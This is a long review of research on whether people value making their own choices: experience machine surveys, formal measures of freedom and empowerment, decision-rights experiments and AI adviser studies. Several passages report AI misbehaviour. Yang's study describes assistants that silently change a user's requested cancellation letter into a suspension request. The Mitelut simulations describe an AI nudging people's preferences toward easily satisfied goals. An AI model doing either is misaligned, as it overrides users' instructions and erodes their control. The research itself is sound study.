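Researchers have tested whether people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they value reality or for another reason, such as status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported his results for three descriptions of the real life outside. Dan Weijers then tested Nozick's case and several new ones in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed one of Weijers's cases.

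| Case | Who answered | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 79 students (Weijers) | 16% |
| Already in a machine, real life is in a maximum-security prison | 24 students (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Already in a machine, no information about real life | Students (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Already in a machine, real life is as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | Students (De Brigard) | 50% |
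| A stranger who would enjoy life more in the machine | 77 students (Weijers) | 54.5% |
| A stranger who would be equally happy either way | 81 people online (Rowland) | 10% |

De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is real. He repeats this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also mentions risk aversion. But his figures don't support this as the full explanation. If people didn't care about reality, nearly everyone who was told nothing about their real life should have stayed in the machine, yet 54% wanted to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed case, but doesn't mention that in this version real life meant prison, which hardly anyone would choose even if they valued reality.

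Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know in it. *Experience machine experiments* describes Basil Smith's suggestion that people may stay to keep their relationships, which would be a sensible reason rather than a bias.

Weijers gave his surveys to first-year marketing and philosophy students in August 2012, and each student saw only one case. His main new case concerned a stranger named Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine without knowing it. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had happened there. Students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and assuming that the machine worked perfectly. Boris would forget the choice and believe that he was in reality. Weijers designed the case so that neither life was simply the status quo, and just over half the students chose the machine. (Rowland gives the sample as 82, but Weijers's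 notes give 77, which fits the percentage.)

In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine, but his experiments suggest a more modest effect. In a 2011 version, 48% chose the machine for a stranger who had been offered a place in one, and 60% did when the stranger had already spent half his life in one. This 12-point difference is much smaller than the gap of nearly 40 points between Nozick's case and Boris's. Choosing for a stranger may itself weaken the bias, but other things changed too. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the case rules out, such as a fear that it would malfunction. In a study by Guido Löhr that the encyclopedia cites, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality imagined the case wrongly in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

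The 2011 version also happened to test whether deciding matters. In it, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", whereas in the 2012 version they only felt as if they did. When the decisions were real, 60% of students chose the machine for Boris, and when they were not, 54.5% did. Samples of 124 and 77 could easily differ by that much through chance, and some students may have missed the clause. Still, the results give no sign that real decisions made a large difference to the students.

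People today make most of their own decisions, so their reluctance to wear the earring may come partly from unfamiliarity. If everybody in a society had worn a harmless earring since childhood and a doctor offered to remove it, many would probably refuse. Their refusal would be no better evidence about whether people should wear one than our reluctance is.

Rowland thought Weijers had made the machine too attractive. Someone could value reality and still choose the machine for Boris because they valued a great deal of pleasure more. Rowland therefore told people that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 out of 81 chose reality. The encyclopedia describes the study as badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection and reports that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. But people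 who have just had to pick an answer may feel they ought to find a reason for it.

Rowland's case is the nearest of these to perfect guidance, because both options are equally satisfying. It also has what philosophers call the freebie problem. Nobody can be completely certain that only pleasure matters, and Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality, so he may as well choose it. Similarly, if Ana would get the same savings plan whoever chose it, and choosing took no effort, even an adviser who saw only a 1% chance that choosing had value of its own would tell her to choose. Agreement among her advisers would not show that the value was large, or even that they believed in it. To find that out, we would need a case in which Ana had to give something up in order to choose.

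## Formal measures of freedom and what they say is lost

Economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to measure how much choice or control a person has. Depending on the measure, Ana loses either none of it or almost all of it when a perfect machine decides for her.

The economists start from a menu, or "opportunity set", which is a list of options from which a person will get exactly one. Ana's menu, for example, might be five savings plans worth 10, 8, 7, 5 and 2 to her. In *Freedom*, a set of university slides, Ryan (2012) asks when one menu offers at least as much freedom as another. Ryan takes the full range of alternatives as given and ignores "negative freedoms", so the comparison doesn't depend on who put the options on the menu or who could remove them.

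### Rating a menu by its best item

The indirect utility of a menu is the value of the best option on it. In symbols, V(M) = max u(x) over all x in the menu M, where u(x) is how much the person values x. Ana has five plans to choose from and values the best one at 10, so her menu's indirect utility is 10. If her agent permanently picks that plan and the other four disappear, the indirect utility is still 10, so by this measure she has lost nothing.

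This is a sensible way to measure how well off a menu leaves someone who chooses well. As a measure of freedom, it has the same problem as Hobbes's theory, which implies that a prisoner can become free by coming to like his cell. It also can't provide evidence that perfect machines are harmless, because it gives the other four plans no weight from the start.

### Counting the options

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) showed that three plausible axioms lead to a very different measure.

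1. All menus with one item offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. If we add the same new item to two menus, their ranking stays the same.

If A, B, C and D are four of the plans, then by the first axiom A alone ties with C alone. Adding B to both keeps the tie, so {A, B} ties with {B, C}. B alone also ties with D alone, and adding C to both shows that {B, C} ties with {C, D}. {A, B} therefore ties with {C, D}, and similar steps show that any two menus of the same size tie. By the second axiom, {A, B} beats {A}, and adding C to both shows that {A, B, C} beats {A, C}, so larger menus beat smaller ones. A menu M thus offers at least as much freedom as a menu N exactly when |M| ≥ |N|, where |M| is the number of items in M. Pattanaik and Xu called this principle "naive".

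When the agent's pick is final, Ana's count falls from five to one. By the first axiom, she is no freer than if the agent had assigned her the plan worth 2, so she loses the same amount of freedom whether the agent chooses well or badly.

Amartya Sen objected that counting ignores how good the options are and how much they differ. Three dreadful savings plans don't seem to offer as much freedom as three excellent ones, and adding a near copy of a plan already on the menu doesn't add much freedom. His point about quality counts against the first axiom, and his point about diversity counts against the third. Suppose A is a share fund, E is almost identical to it, and C is an ordinary savings account. A alone ties with C alone, so the two menus should still tie after we add E to both. But {C, E} gives Ana a real alternative, while {A, E} gives her two nearly identical funds.

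*Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares ranking sets of options by size with ranking them by range, and looks for ways to settle conflicts between the two. Ranking by range still implies that Ana loses some freedom to the machine if the plans differ a lot.

Counting only the options worth choosing makes it harder to show that the machine takes something away. If just one of the five plans is worth choosing for someone with Ana's aims, the count is one both before and after the machine arrives, so the measure again shows no loss. We could instead count the options that would suit different reasonable people, as Jones and Sugden suggested. A cautious saver and a bold one would want different plans, so more than one would count. But then Ana's freedom depends on other people's tastes, and she may reasonably wonder why those should matter to her.

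### When tastes may change

One answer is that Ana might become one of those people. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who consider a menu at least as good as any smaller menu taken from it, and who may consider two menus together better than either alone. Kreps showed that we can explain these preferences by supposing that people don't know what they will want when they come to choose. A menu's value is then the probability-weighted average of the value of its best item under each possible set of tastes. In symbols, V(M) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s), where p(s) is the probability that the person will have tastes s.

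Suppose plan A is worth 10 to Ana and plan B is worth 6, but there is a 30% chance that her tastes will change so that A is worth 2 and B is worth 9.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ana locks in B now | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 | 6.9 |
| Ana locks in A now | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 | 7.6 |
| Ana chooses later | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 | 9.7 |
| A machine tracks her tastes and chooses later | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 | 9.7 |

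Keeping the choice open is worth 2.1 more than locking in the better plan, which is a good reason not to sign a binding contract today. But the machine also gets her 9.7 without her having to do anything. If it detected only nine in ten changes of taste, she would get 9.49, and she might accept losing 0.21 so that she never has to read about pensions again. So flexibility matters to her only as protection against mistakes about her future tastes, and this doesn't support Carter's view that freedom has value as such.

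The formula has a worse problem if the machine can influence what Ana wants. Her old tastes happen to give the highest value, so an agent that kept her fond of A would raise the value of her menu from 9.7 to 10 by removing the 30% chance of disappointment. The agent that taught Ana to love beaches would also score well, since it replaced a taste that was hard to satisfy with an easy one.

### Control measured in bits

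Engineers use channel capacity to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. In 2005 the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied the idea to the link between what an agent does and what happens next, and called the measure empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) describes it as the influence an agent has on its environment and can perceive.

Someone who sees only which plan Ana ends up with can work out what she asked for if her instruction decided the plan, but learns nothing about her instruction if it made no difference. Mutual information, written I(A; S), measures how much an observer can learn about an action A (here, Ana's instruction) from a later state S (the plan). It is measured in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions p(a) of actions.

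If Ana can reliably get any of the five plans, her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. If she can't affect which plan she gets, it is zero. If there are two plans and a fault reverses her instruction one time in ten, her empowerment is 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.53 bits. The fault removes nearly half of the one bit she would have without it.

Suppose a machine reads Ana's tastes perfectly and takes no instructions from her. By Kreps's measure she has the full 9.7, because the plan changes whenever her tastes do. Her empowerment is zero, because nothing she does affects the plan. Someone who thinks she has lost nothing has to say it is enough that her wishes determine the result, even though her actions don't.

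### The override that Ana never uses

Empowerment takes into account every instruction Ana could give, including those she never will. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a measure of possibility, not actual reward. An override she has never used therefore counts in full, and her empowerment is 2.32 bits, the same as that of a woman who reviews her plans every spring.

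*Active Inference* (2026) calls this potential empowerment. Once an agent has preferences, the range of actions it will actually take narrows, which reduces its empowerment. By that stricter standard, Ana has zero bits if she is certain to accept whatever the agent picks, even though nobody has taken anything from her. The paper also distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. If the company had secretly disconnected the override, Ana would believe she had 2.32 bits but have none.

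The company's unused power is harder to capture. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calculates a person's empowerment by averaging over what the machine actually does. If we treat Ana's agent and the company behind it as a single machine, the probability of each result is p(s | a) = Σ π(r) P(s | a, r), where r is something the machine might do and π(r) is how often it does it. If the company could remove the override but never will, π(r) is zero for removal, and that term drops out of the sum. Ana's empowerment is then the same as it would be if the company couldn't remove the override.

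| Arrangement | Best item | Number of options | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana picks one of the five plans | 10 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| The agent picks the best plan, and Ana never uses her override | 10 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| The same, but the company could remove the override and never will | 10 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| The agent's pick is final and always the best | 10 | 1 | 0 bits |
| The agent's pick is final and always the worst | 2 | 1 | 0 bits |

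Someone who understands freedom as non-domination would say that Ana becomes unfree in the third row, where none of the numbers change. A 1% chance that the company removes the override would reduce her empowerment only to about 2.30 bits, if she could tell when it had happened. Carter and Kramer's probability view gives much the same result, for the same reason.

### Control over things that matter

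Empowerment also leaves out what people want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and an assistant that can unlock either the goals or a board of seven switches that nobody cares about. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals unlocked, there are only 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or never reach any. An assistant designed to maximize empowerment would therefore unlock the switches and leave every goal out of reach. Ana's agent could do something similar by keeping its pick final while letting her redesign her account statements in many ways.

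Empowerment can also be high when a person is wrong about what her actions do. If Ana has two buttons for two plans and someone has swapped the labels, each button still reliably produces a different plan, so her empowerment is one bit. But she always gets the wrong plan until she discovers the swap.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids both problems with the measure W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ. The sum runs over many possible goals, and V(g) is the probability that a person would reach goal g if she pursued it. Setting ζ above 1 makes reliable options count for more than gambles. If each of Ana's five plans is a goal she could certainly reach, W is log₂ 5 again. The measure deliberately doesn't depend on learning what people currently want, because preferences change and are hard to identify. So W, unlike Kreps's measure, would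 not rise just because a machine had made Ana's tastes easier to satisfy.

Heitzig and Potham's measure also comes closer than the others to accounting for power that a machine has but doesn't use. Their model predicts a person's choices by assuming she expects the machine to take the worst action still open to it. Suppose Ana's agent obeys every instruction but has never committed itself to doing so, and could give her any plan. Expecting the worst, she has no reason to press one button instead of another, so the model predicts that she will press one at random and get the plan she wants one time in five. With ζ = 2, the sum is 5 × (1/5)² = 0.2, and W falls from 2.32 to −2.32 bits. If the agent binds itself to obey, W returns to 2.32 bits. Heitzig and Potham say they make this assumption to give the machine a reason to commit itself, not because people really think this way.

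However, they make it only about the machine. In the model, the person has fixed expectations about what other people will do. If she expects the human operator to leave her override in place, his ability to remove it makes no difference, just as it makes no difference to her empowerment.

### Measuring a town

Adding up one person's options is also a poor way to describe a town. A resident who cannot affect the allocation system has zero bits of control over it, and giving her a vote would add almost nothing. If she and 10,000 other residents vote between two allocation rules, and the others all toss coins, her vote decides the result about 0.8% of the time, which gives her roughly 0.00005 bits. If the residents could act as one person, they would have one bit. Their individual scores add up to less than half a bit, so even the total understates what the town loses when the operator takes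 over.

Increasing one person's control can also reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) identified 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximized its user's empowerment disempowered a bystander. When the assistant maximized the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained empowerment in 52% of the layouts and saw no significant change in the rest. But across all 106, the user earned less reward and the bystander earned more. A parent's power to override the town's system would likewise reduce other parents' control, because the popular school has limited places.

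Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that favours equality. In one version, the machine tries to minimise the sum of 1/X, where X is roughly the number of goals each person can reach. If one resident can reach nine goals and another can reach one, the sum is about 1.11. If each can reach five, it is 0.4, so the machine chooses the second arrangement. This seems a reasonable way to share out school places, though the residents might want a say in whether to use it.

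### Whether doing what people intend protects their agency

The agent that raised Ana's score by keeping her fond of plan A did nothing she would have complained about. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that this is a general danger with AI systems that do what people intend, understand their values perfectly and do not seek power. People judge such systems by whether they approve of what the systems do, but the systems also influence what people approve of. The systems can win more approval by shifting people towards goals that are easy to satisfy, and people may lose real control over their lives while feeling as much in control as ever.

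As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to calculate people's agency separately from how well the systems serve them. They define agency as F = Σ f(g), the sum of what each possible goal contributes to it, and they penalize any action that reduces a contribution. If each available savings plan contributes 1, F is the number of plans, so this is close to Pattanaik and Xu's counting with a penalty for every lost option. Sen's objection applies again, since somebody has to decide which goals to include and how much each is worth. Mitelut and colleagues allow the penalty to be infinite, and an AI system under that rule could never help Ana buy an annuity, because buying one rules out other uses for her money. They count freedom from domination as part of agency, citing Pettit, but don't specify f, so whoever applies the formula decides whether an operator's unused power reduces agency.

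They also ran simulations in which simple artificial agents, standing in for people, repeatedly chose among four actions with the same long-run reward. The value of each action drifted at random. An AI system worked out which action was best at each moment and nudged that action's value upwards, with 1/200 of the force of the random drift. Within 10,000 steps, the agents came to depend almost entirely on one action, even when the AI system kept to the values that the agents had at the start.

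A steady push of 1/200 can add up because random changes mostly cancel out. In a simple random walk of 10,000 steps, the random steps typically produce a net movement of about 100 steps, while a steady push of 1/200 of a step contributes 50. The simulation therefore makes it plausible that an influence too small to notice on any given day could matter a great deal over the years. It doesn't show how often this happens to people, because Mitelut and colleagues built the push into their model and included nothing to resist it, such as boredom or a friend who suggests the mountains.

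The agents also earned far more reward than they did without the AI system, so someone who cares only about results would say that it helped them. Nothing prevented them from taking the other three actions, and a simple count would still give them four options. Only their behaviour narrowed, so the claim that they lost agency has to depend on more than which options are open.

In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that agency shouldn't need separate treatment. Wanting to keep several good options is a typical human value, the commenter argued, so an AI system that learned our values properly would learn this one too. One of the paper's defenders replied that agency needs priority because human values are flexible and biology sets no firm limit on how far they can change. This reply is good if the system keeps updating its model of what people value. If Ana gradually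 stops caring about having a choice, a system that follows her values will stop offering her one. The reply is weaker if the system's model of her values was fixed before it began to influence her, although the simulations suggest that even this may not prevent the narrowing.

The published version, *Position* (2024), is more cautious. The earlier summary held that AI systems aligned only with people's intentions were certain to reduce human agency, whereas *Position* says that such alignment is insufficient and that preserving agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for".

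*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tries to measure whether AI assistants support people's agency in practice. It uses language models to simulate users' questions and grade the assistants' answers for six kinds of behaviour. It found low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, the behaviour closest to the concern of Mitelut and colleagues. More capable models and those with more training to follow instructions were not consistently better.

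Using machines as judges fits the original proposal, which is that AI systems must evaluate their own effects on human agency because people's judgments are too easy to influence. But Ana would then have to trust a machine's judgment that she was still free. If she doubted it, she would need a way to check it that the machine had not already influenced.

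## Experiments on keeping and giving up decisions

To find out how much people value deciding, researchers charge them for it and see who pays. They also have to rule out that people pay because they mistrust whoever would decide instead or think they would choose better themselves, since neither would be a reason to keep a decision from a perfect machine.

### The price of staying in charge

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed a two-part experiment to separate the instrumental value of a decision right from its intrinsic value, meaning whatever it is worth to someone beyond the results it brings. The participants were mostly students in Zurich. Of these participants, 69 played the "principal", and each faced a different "agent" in every game.

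In the first part, the principal starts with the right to run a project. Whoever runs it chooses between two versions, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. That person also chooses, and pays for, an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Without knowing what effort the agent has chosen, the principal names the lowest effort from him at which she would hand over the right. He gets it only if his effort is at least that high, so she does best to name the level at which she would be equally happy either way.

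In one of the ten games, the principal earns 220 points if her preferred version succeeds, 190 if the agent's succeeds, and 100 if either fails. The cost of effort is its square divided by 100. Suppose she chooses an effort of 50 for herself, which costs 25 points, and requires at least 40 from the agent. These choices define the first two lotteries below. The third is the one she would face if she had required 60 from the agent.

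| Who is in charge | If the project succeeds | If it fails | Average for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal, with effort 50 | 50% chance of 195 | 50% chance of 75 | 135 |
| The agent, with effort 40 | 40% chance of 190 | 60% chance of 100 | 136 |
| The agent, with effort 60 | 60% chance of 190 | 40% chance of 100 | 154 |

A principal who requires 40 is indifferent between two lotteries with almost the same average, so she seems to place little value on being in charge. One who requires 60 is indifferent between an average of 135 points when she is in charge and 154 when the agent is, so being in charge seems to be worth about 19 points to her.

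But averages can mislead because people differ in how much they dislike risk. So in the second part, the principals saw the lotteries their own answers had produced, in random order and with no mention of agents or projects. For each lottery, they stated the smallest certain sum they would accept instead, under rules that rewarded honest answers. A dislike of risk affects both parts, so it can't explain a difference between them. If the second principal would accept 120 points instead of the first lottery and 138 instead of the third, being in charge was worth 18 points to her, a premium of 15%.

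Bartling and colleagues found that principals valued the lotteries with the agent in charge an average of 16.7% more than those with themselves in charge. The average premium was positive in all ten games. It was positive for 83% of the principals and negative for 16%. When the payoffs doubled, the premium in points roughly doubled too, so people weren't just giving up a few points because they enjoyed playing.

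The premium was larger when the two people's interests agreed than when they conflicted most. In two games both versions of the project paid the same, so the principal had no reason to fear the agent's choice. These games are the closest to Ana's situation, where the agent wants what she wants, and people still gave up money to stay in charge.

However, part of this pattern could arise if principals follow a simple rule and hand over a decision only when the agent will try at least as hard as they would. In the game above, someone who cares only about her average winnings would choose an effort of 60 for herself but require only 40 from the agent, since he pays for his own effort. If she requires 60 because that seems fair, she will appear to pay a premium of about 13% for control, even though she doesn't value it. With the payoffs that Bartling and colleagues used, the same rule creates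 an apparent premium of 39% when interests agree completely and none in the four games with the most conflict. The premium they measured was still positive in those four games, so the rule cannot explain all of it, but it could explain why agreement made the premium larger.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment with 210 participants and found almost the same premium among individuals. They also had pairs play the principal together, talking through online chat. Pairs who communicated well and agreed easily showed a much smaller premium, often close to zero. Pairs who communicated less and were unhappy with how they decided showed about twice the individual premium.

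Buffat and colleagues sorted the pairs by how they had behaved, so we can't tell whether conflict caused the higher premium. People who have had a good discussion may feel less need to hold on to a decision. Or pairs who talked more may have understood the game better and noticed that asking too much of the agent cost them money. If so, individuals pay some of the premium by mistake.

### What people want control for

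People might pay to stay in charge because they dislike being subject to someone else's decision, enjoy deciding for others, or want to carry out their own decisions. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives by changing who would decide if the principal gave up control. They used Bartling's method in France and Japan and analysed the choices of 274 principals, all students. These are the average premiums in points, calculated from their results.

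| Who decides if the principal hands over | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41 | 19 |
| A computer program, on behalf of another person | 42 | 31 |
| A computer program, with nobody else involved | 37 | 41 |

When only a program is involved, the principal can't be escaping another person's interference or exercising power over anyone. Ferreira and colleagues therefore attribute the premium in the last row to "self-reliance", a desire to carry out one's own decision. Comparing the first two rows shows how much independence from other people adds, and comparing the last two shows how much power adds. Neither effect was statistically significant at the 5% level in either country, and in Japan both estimates were negative.

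So the premium for control persisted when the delegate was a machine. But unlike Ana's agent, this machine chose its effort at random and always picked a version of the project that paid the other side at least as much as any other. The principals knew this and could set a minimum to protect themselves against low effort, and extra sessions found no significant dislike of leaving things to chance. Still, the experiment doesn't show that people would pay to keep a decision from a machine that had proved better at it than they were.

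"Self-reliance" is also a generous name for whatever remains when no other people are involved, since a principal who hands over the decision only if the program's effort matches her own would also show a premium here. Ferreira and colleagues describe the set-up as abstract and demanding, and note that an earlier experiment with a different design (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2017) found that independence from others did matter.

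These results weaken any argument that the republican view of freedom must be right because everybody dislikes being under another person's control, since people gave up nothing extra to avoid it. The results count less clearly against the republican view itself. Unlike a kindly master, the agent in this game was an anonymous stranger who could make one decision, and only if the principal let him. A republican can add that people may have good reason to object to somebody's power over them even if they wouldn't pay to escape it.

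### Betting on yourself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler task. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves to answer one quiz question correctly or on a partner to answer a different one, and won money if the chosen person was right. They had already estimated the chance of each correct answer, so Owens and colleagues could separate a wish to rely on oneself from overconfidence. If participants had cared only about money and acted on their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to sacrifice 8% to 15% of the expected winnings to do so.

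A 2012 working paper describes the design in more detail and reports a smaller gap. In that version, Owens and colleagues tested 108 people at the University of Delaware. Those in the three main groups saw a question for 15 seconds, estimated the chances, and later chose between bets worth $20 with their estimates on the screen. They bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, compared with the 56.3% their estimates implied. A fourth group, which saw the questions but made no estimates, bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the estimates on the screen discouraged people from openly choosing the worse bet.

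The individual results help with the problem of the tie, in which Ana would get the same savings plan whoever chose it. Of 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule, 18 gave up expected winnings to bet on themselves, 6 gave them up to avoid doing so, and 45 never gave them up for either reason. But 26 of those 45 had faced two bets they considered equally good, and 19 of the 26 bet on themselves every time. Many people therefore prefer to rely on themselves when they lose nothing by it, but fewer will give up expected winnings to do so.

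Betting on your own answer isn't quite the same as making your own decision. Someone may enjoy trying to win her own $20, while Ana gets no such enjoyment from picking a pension. People may also dislike betting on a stranger because they know less about a stranger than about themselves. Owens and colleagues tested this second explanation by telling some participants how well their partner had done on a similar quiz and how many people had answered the question correctly. In this group the overall gap between actual and predicted choices almost disappeared, falling to 0.4 percentage points. The average individual's willingness to pay didn't fall, however. The two results differed partly because a few people who often bet on their partners pulled the overall gap down. A preference for control is therefore a plausible explanation, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

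### Whether deciding makes people more satisfied

People who pay to keep a decision may not be happier for having made it. *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing* (Botti and Iyengar, 2004) used imagined scenarios and laboratory studies, and found that choosing made people more satisfied only when the options were attractive. People had not predicted this before they chose. So if Ana likes all the savings plans on offer, picking one herself may add to her pleasure in it, but it probably wouldn't if all the plans were bad.

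Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, analysed 19 interviews with parents whose newborn babies had died after a decision to limit life support. Nine interviews were in the United States, where the parents had made the decision, and ten were in France, where the doctors had made it.

The American parents generally expressed more grief, and often guilt. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt. But parents in both countries had mixed feelings about who should decide. Most of the Americans seemed satisfied to have taken part in decisions about treatment, yet wished they had not had to make this one. Some French parents were relieved that the doctors had decided, while others were upset that nobody had asked them. Almost everyone wanted to be kept informed.

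The interviews alone can't show that deciding caused the guilt. French doctors gave parents less information about alternatives, American parents dealt with more changes of medical staff, and the two countries may differ in how much people trust doctors. Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which Cornell University students imagined being the parents of a very ill premature baby.

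In the first experiment, 177 students read about a baby called Julie. Some had to choose between continuing her treatment, with a 40% chance of death or severe disability, and withdrawing it, after which she would certainly die. Others read that the doctors had explained both options and decided to withdraw treatment. A third group read that the doctors had withdrawn treatment, with no mention of an alternative. The table compares ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, for the students whose scenario ended with treatment being withdrawn.

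| Who decided | Negative feelings | Liked having, or not having, to decide | Would rather have had the opposite arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 7.35 | 1.60 | 2.74 |
| The doctors, after explaining both options | 6.61 | 6.54 | 4.76 |
| The doctors, without mentioning an alternative | 7.53 | 5.77 | 4.48 |

The students who chose felt worse than those whose doctors had explained both options, but were more confident that the decision was right. They hated having to decide but had little wish for the doctors to decide instead. Someone who surveyed only their feelings would have concluded that the decision should be taken away from them, and most of them would probably have objected.

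Handing over the decision brought relief only when the doctors explained it. Without an explanation, students felt as bad as those who had chosen for themselves. This finding bears on Danaher's suggestion that machines could relieve people of tragic choices. The doctors in this study were human specialists, so the results don't show whether a program's decision would comfort a parent in the same way. To do so, the program would probably have to present the alternatives.

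In a later experiment, 145 students imagined being the parents, and the doctors told some of them that nothing could be done except withdraw treatment. Among these students, those who made the choice themselves felt no worse than those for whom the doctors made it (6.81 and 6.89). When the doctors didn't say this, the students who chose felt worse (7.42 and 6.40). Botti and colleagues think that a clear recommendation made the choosers feel less like the cause of the death. Similarly, if Ana's agent marked the best of her five plans, she would still make the choice, but she might feel that it was hardly her doing.

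Students who spend 15 minutes imagining a baby's death are a poor substitute for bereaved parents, and few decisions are this terrible, so the results may not apply to ordinary ones. Still, the interviews and the experiments agree, which makes it likely that the burden of deciding is real. That doesn't mean parents should give up the decision, since some people accept guilt as part of taking responsibility for a child.

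### Defending a choice you never made

If people couldn't tell whether a result was their own choice, their satisfaction with it would be poor evidence that they had chosen it. The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with colleagues, tested whether people could tell in an experiment published in 2005. They showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some rounds, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

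Participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained why they had chosen a face they had actually turned down, and some mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness, and later found it among supermarket shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas.

The experiments show that someone can sincerely defend a result as her own choice when it isn't, but not that people have no real preferences. The faces belonged to strangers, and participants had little reason to care which photograph they were holding. Someone would notice if a stranger replaced her husband. Ana's savings plan is probably more like the photographs, because she may not remember much about the plans she rejected.

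These findings could support the view that nothing is lost when perfect machines decide for us. If Ana can't tell the agent's choice from her own, she doesn't seem to miss making it. But the participants in Johansson and Hall's experiment were satisfied partly because they had a false belief about what had happened. They were satisfied without endorsing the outcome, and might have changed their minds if an experimenter had shown them both photographs again.

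Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, found something similar in an experiment where an AI system carried out a decision. Yang studied assistants that build a picture of a user from earlier conversations and then prioritize it over the user's current request. In tests of six language models, some resisted requests that conflicted with this picture, and others changed their output without telling the user. Yang then gave 360 people the same conversation history and instruction, and varied how the assistant responded.

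In one version, the assistant was supposed to help with a cancellation but instead wrote a letter asking for a suspension. Three-quarters of the people given this letter sent it. Eleven of the senders still said at the end that they intended to cancel, so the letter did not do what they wanted. The other senders may have come to prefer a suspension, or may have adjusted their intention to fit the letter. The result doesn't show which happened, and only the second would resemble choice blindness.

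When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent matched the instruction. Yang therefore argues that we should judge assistants by whether the completed action matches the instruction, not only by whether the user completes the task. An assistant that argues with Ana is more annoying than one that silently changes her letter, but she knows there is something to override.

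### Handing decisions to machines

Before chatbots became common, research on delegating to machines mostly dealt with statistical forecasts. In experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid people for accurate forecasts of students' test scores. Participants could rely on their own judgment or on a statistical model that they knew to be imperfect. Only about a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them slightly. The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference.

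These experiments suggest that people want some control over a machine but may not need much. That is encouraging if a small adjustment lets them correct mistakes, but less so if it only makes them comfortable. Ana's company could give her a dial that hardly affected her savings, and she might become much happier to use the agent because she felt more in control than she was. The forecasting experiments also don't show how people would treat a machine that never made a mistake, since participants could reasonably hope to improve an imperfect one by adjusting it.

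*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose between AI advisers that match their values in different ways. In the study, 121 people in the United States and Britain answered a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. Three advisers responded to each dilemma. For someone who put family first, one adviser recommended family time because being there for the children matters. Another recommended it because it would leave her free for a bigger job later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help her look after the children.

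When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they most often picked an adviser who shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). They may have wanted to hear a good case against what they were inclined to do. If so, people don't want a machine adviser that always recommends what they would have chosen anyway. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire. A participant who put family first might have wanted the promotion all along, in which case the adviser who recommended it agreed with her.

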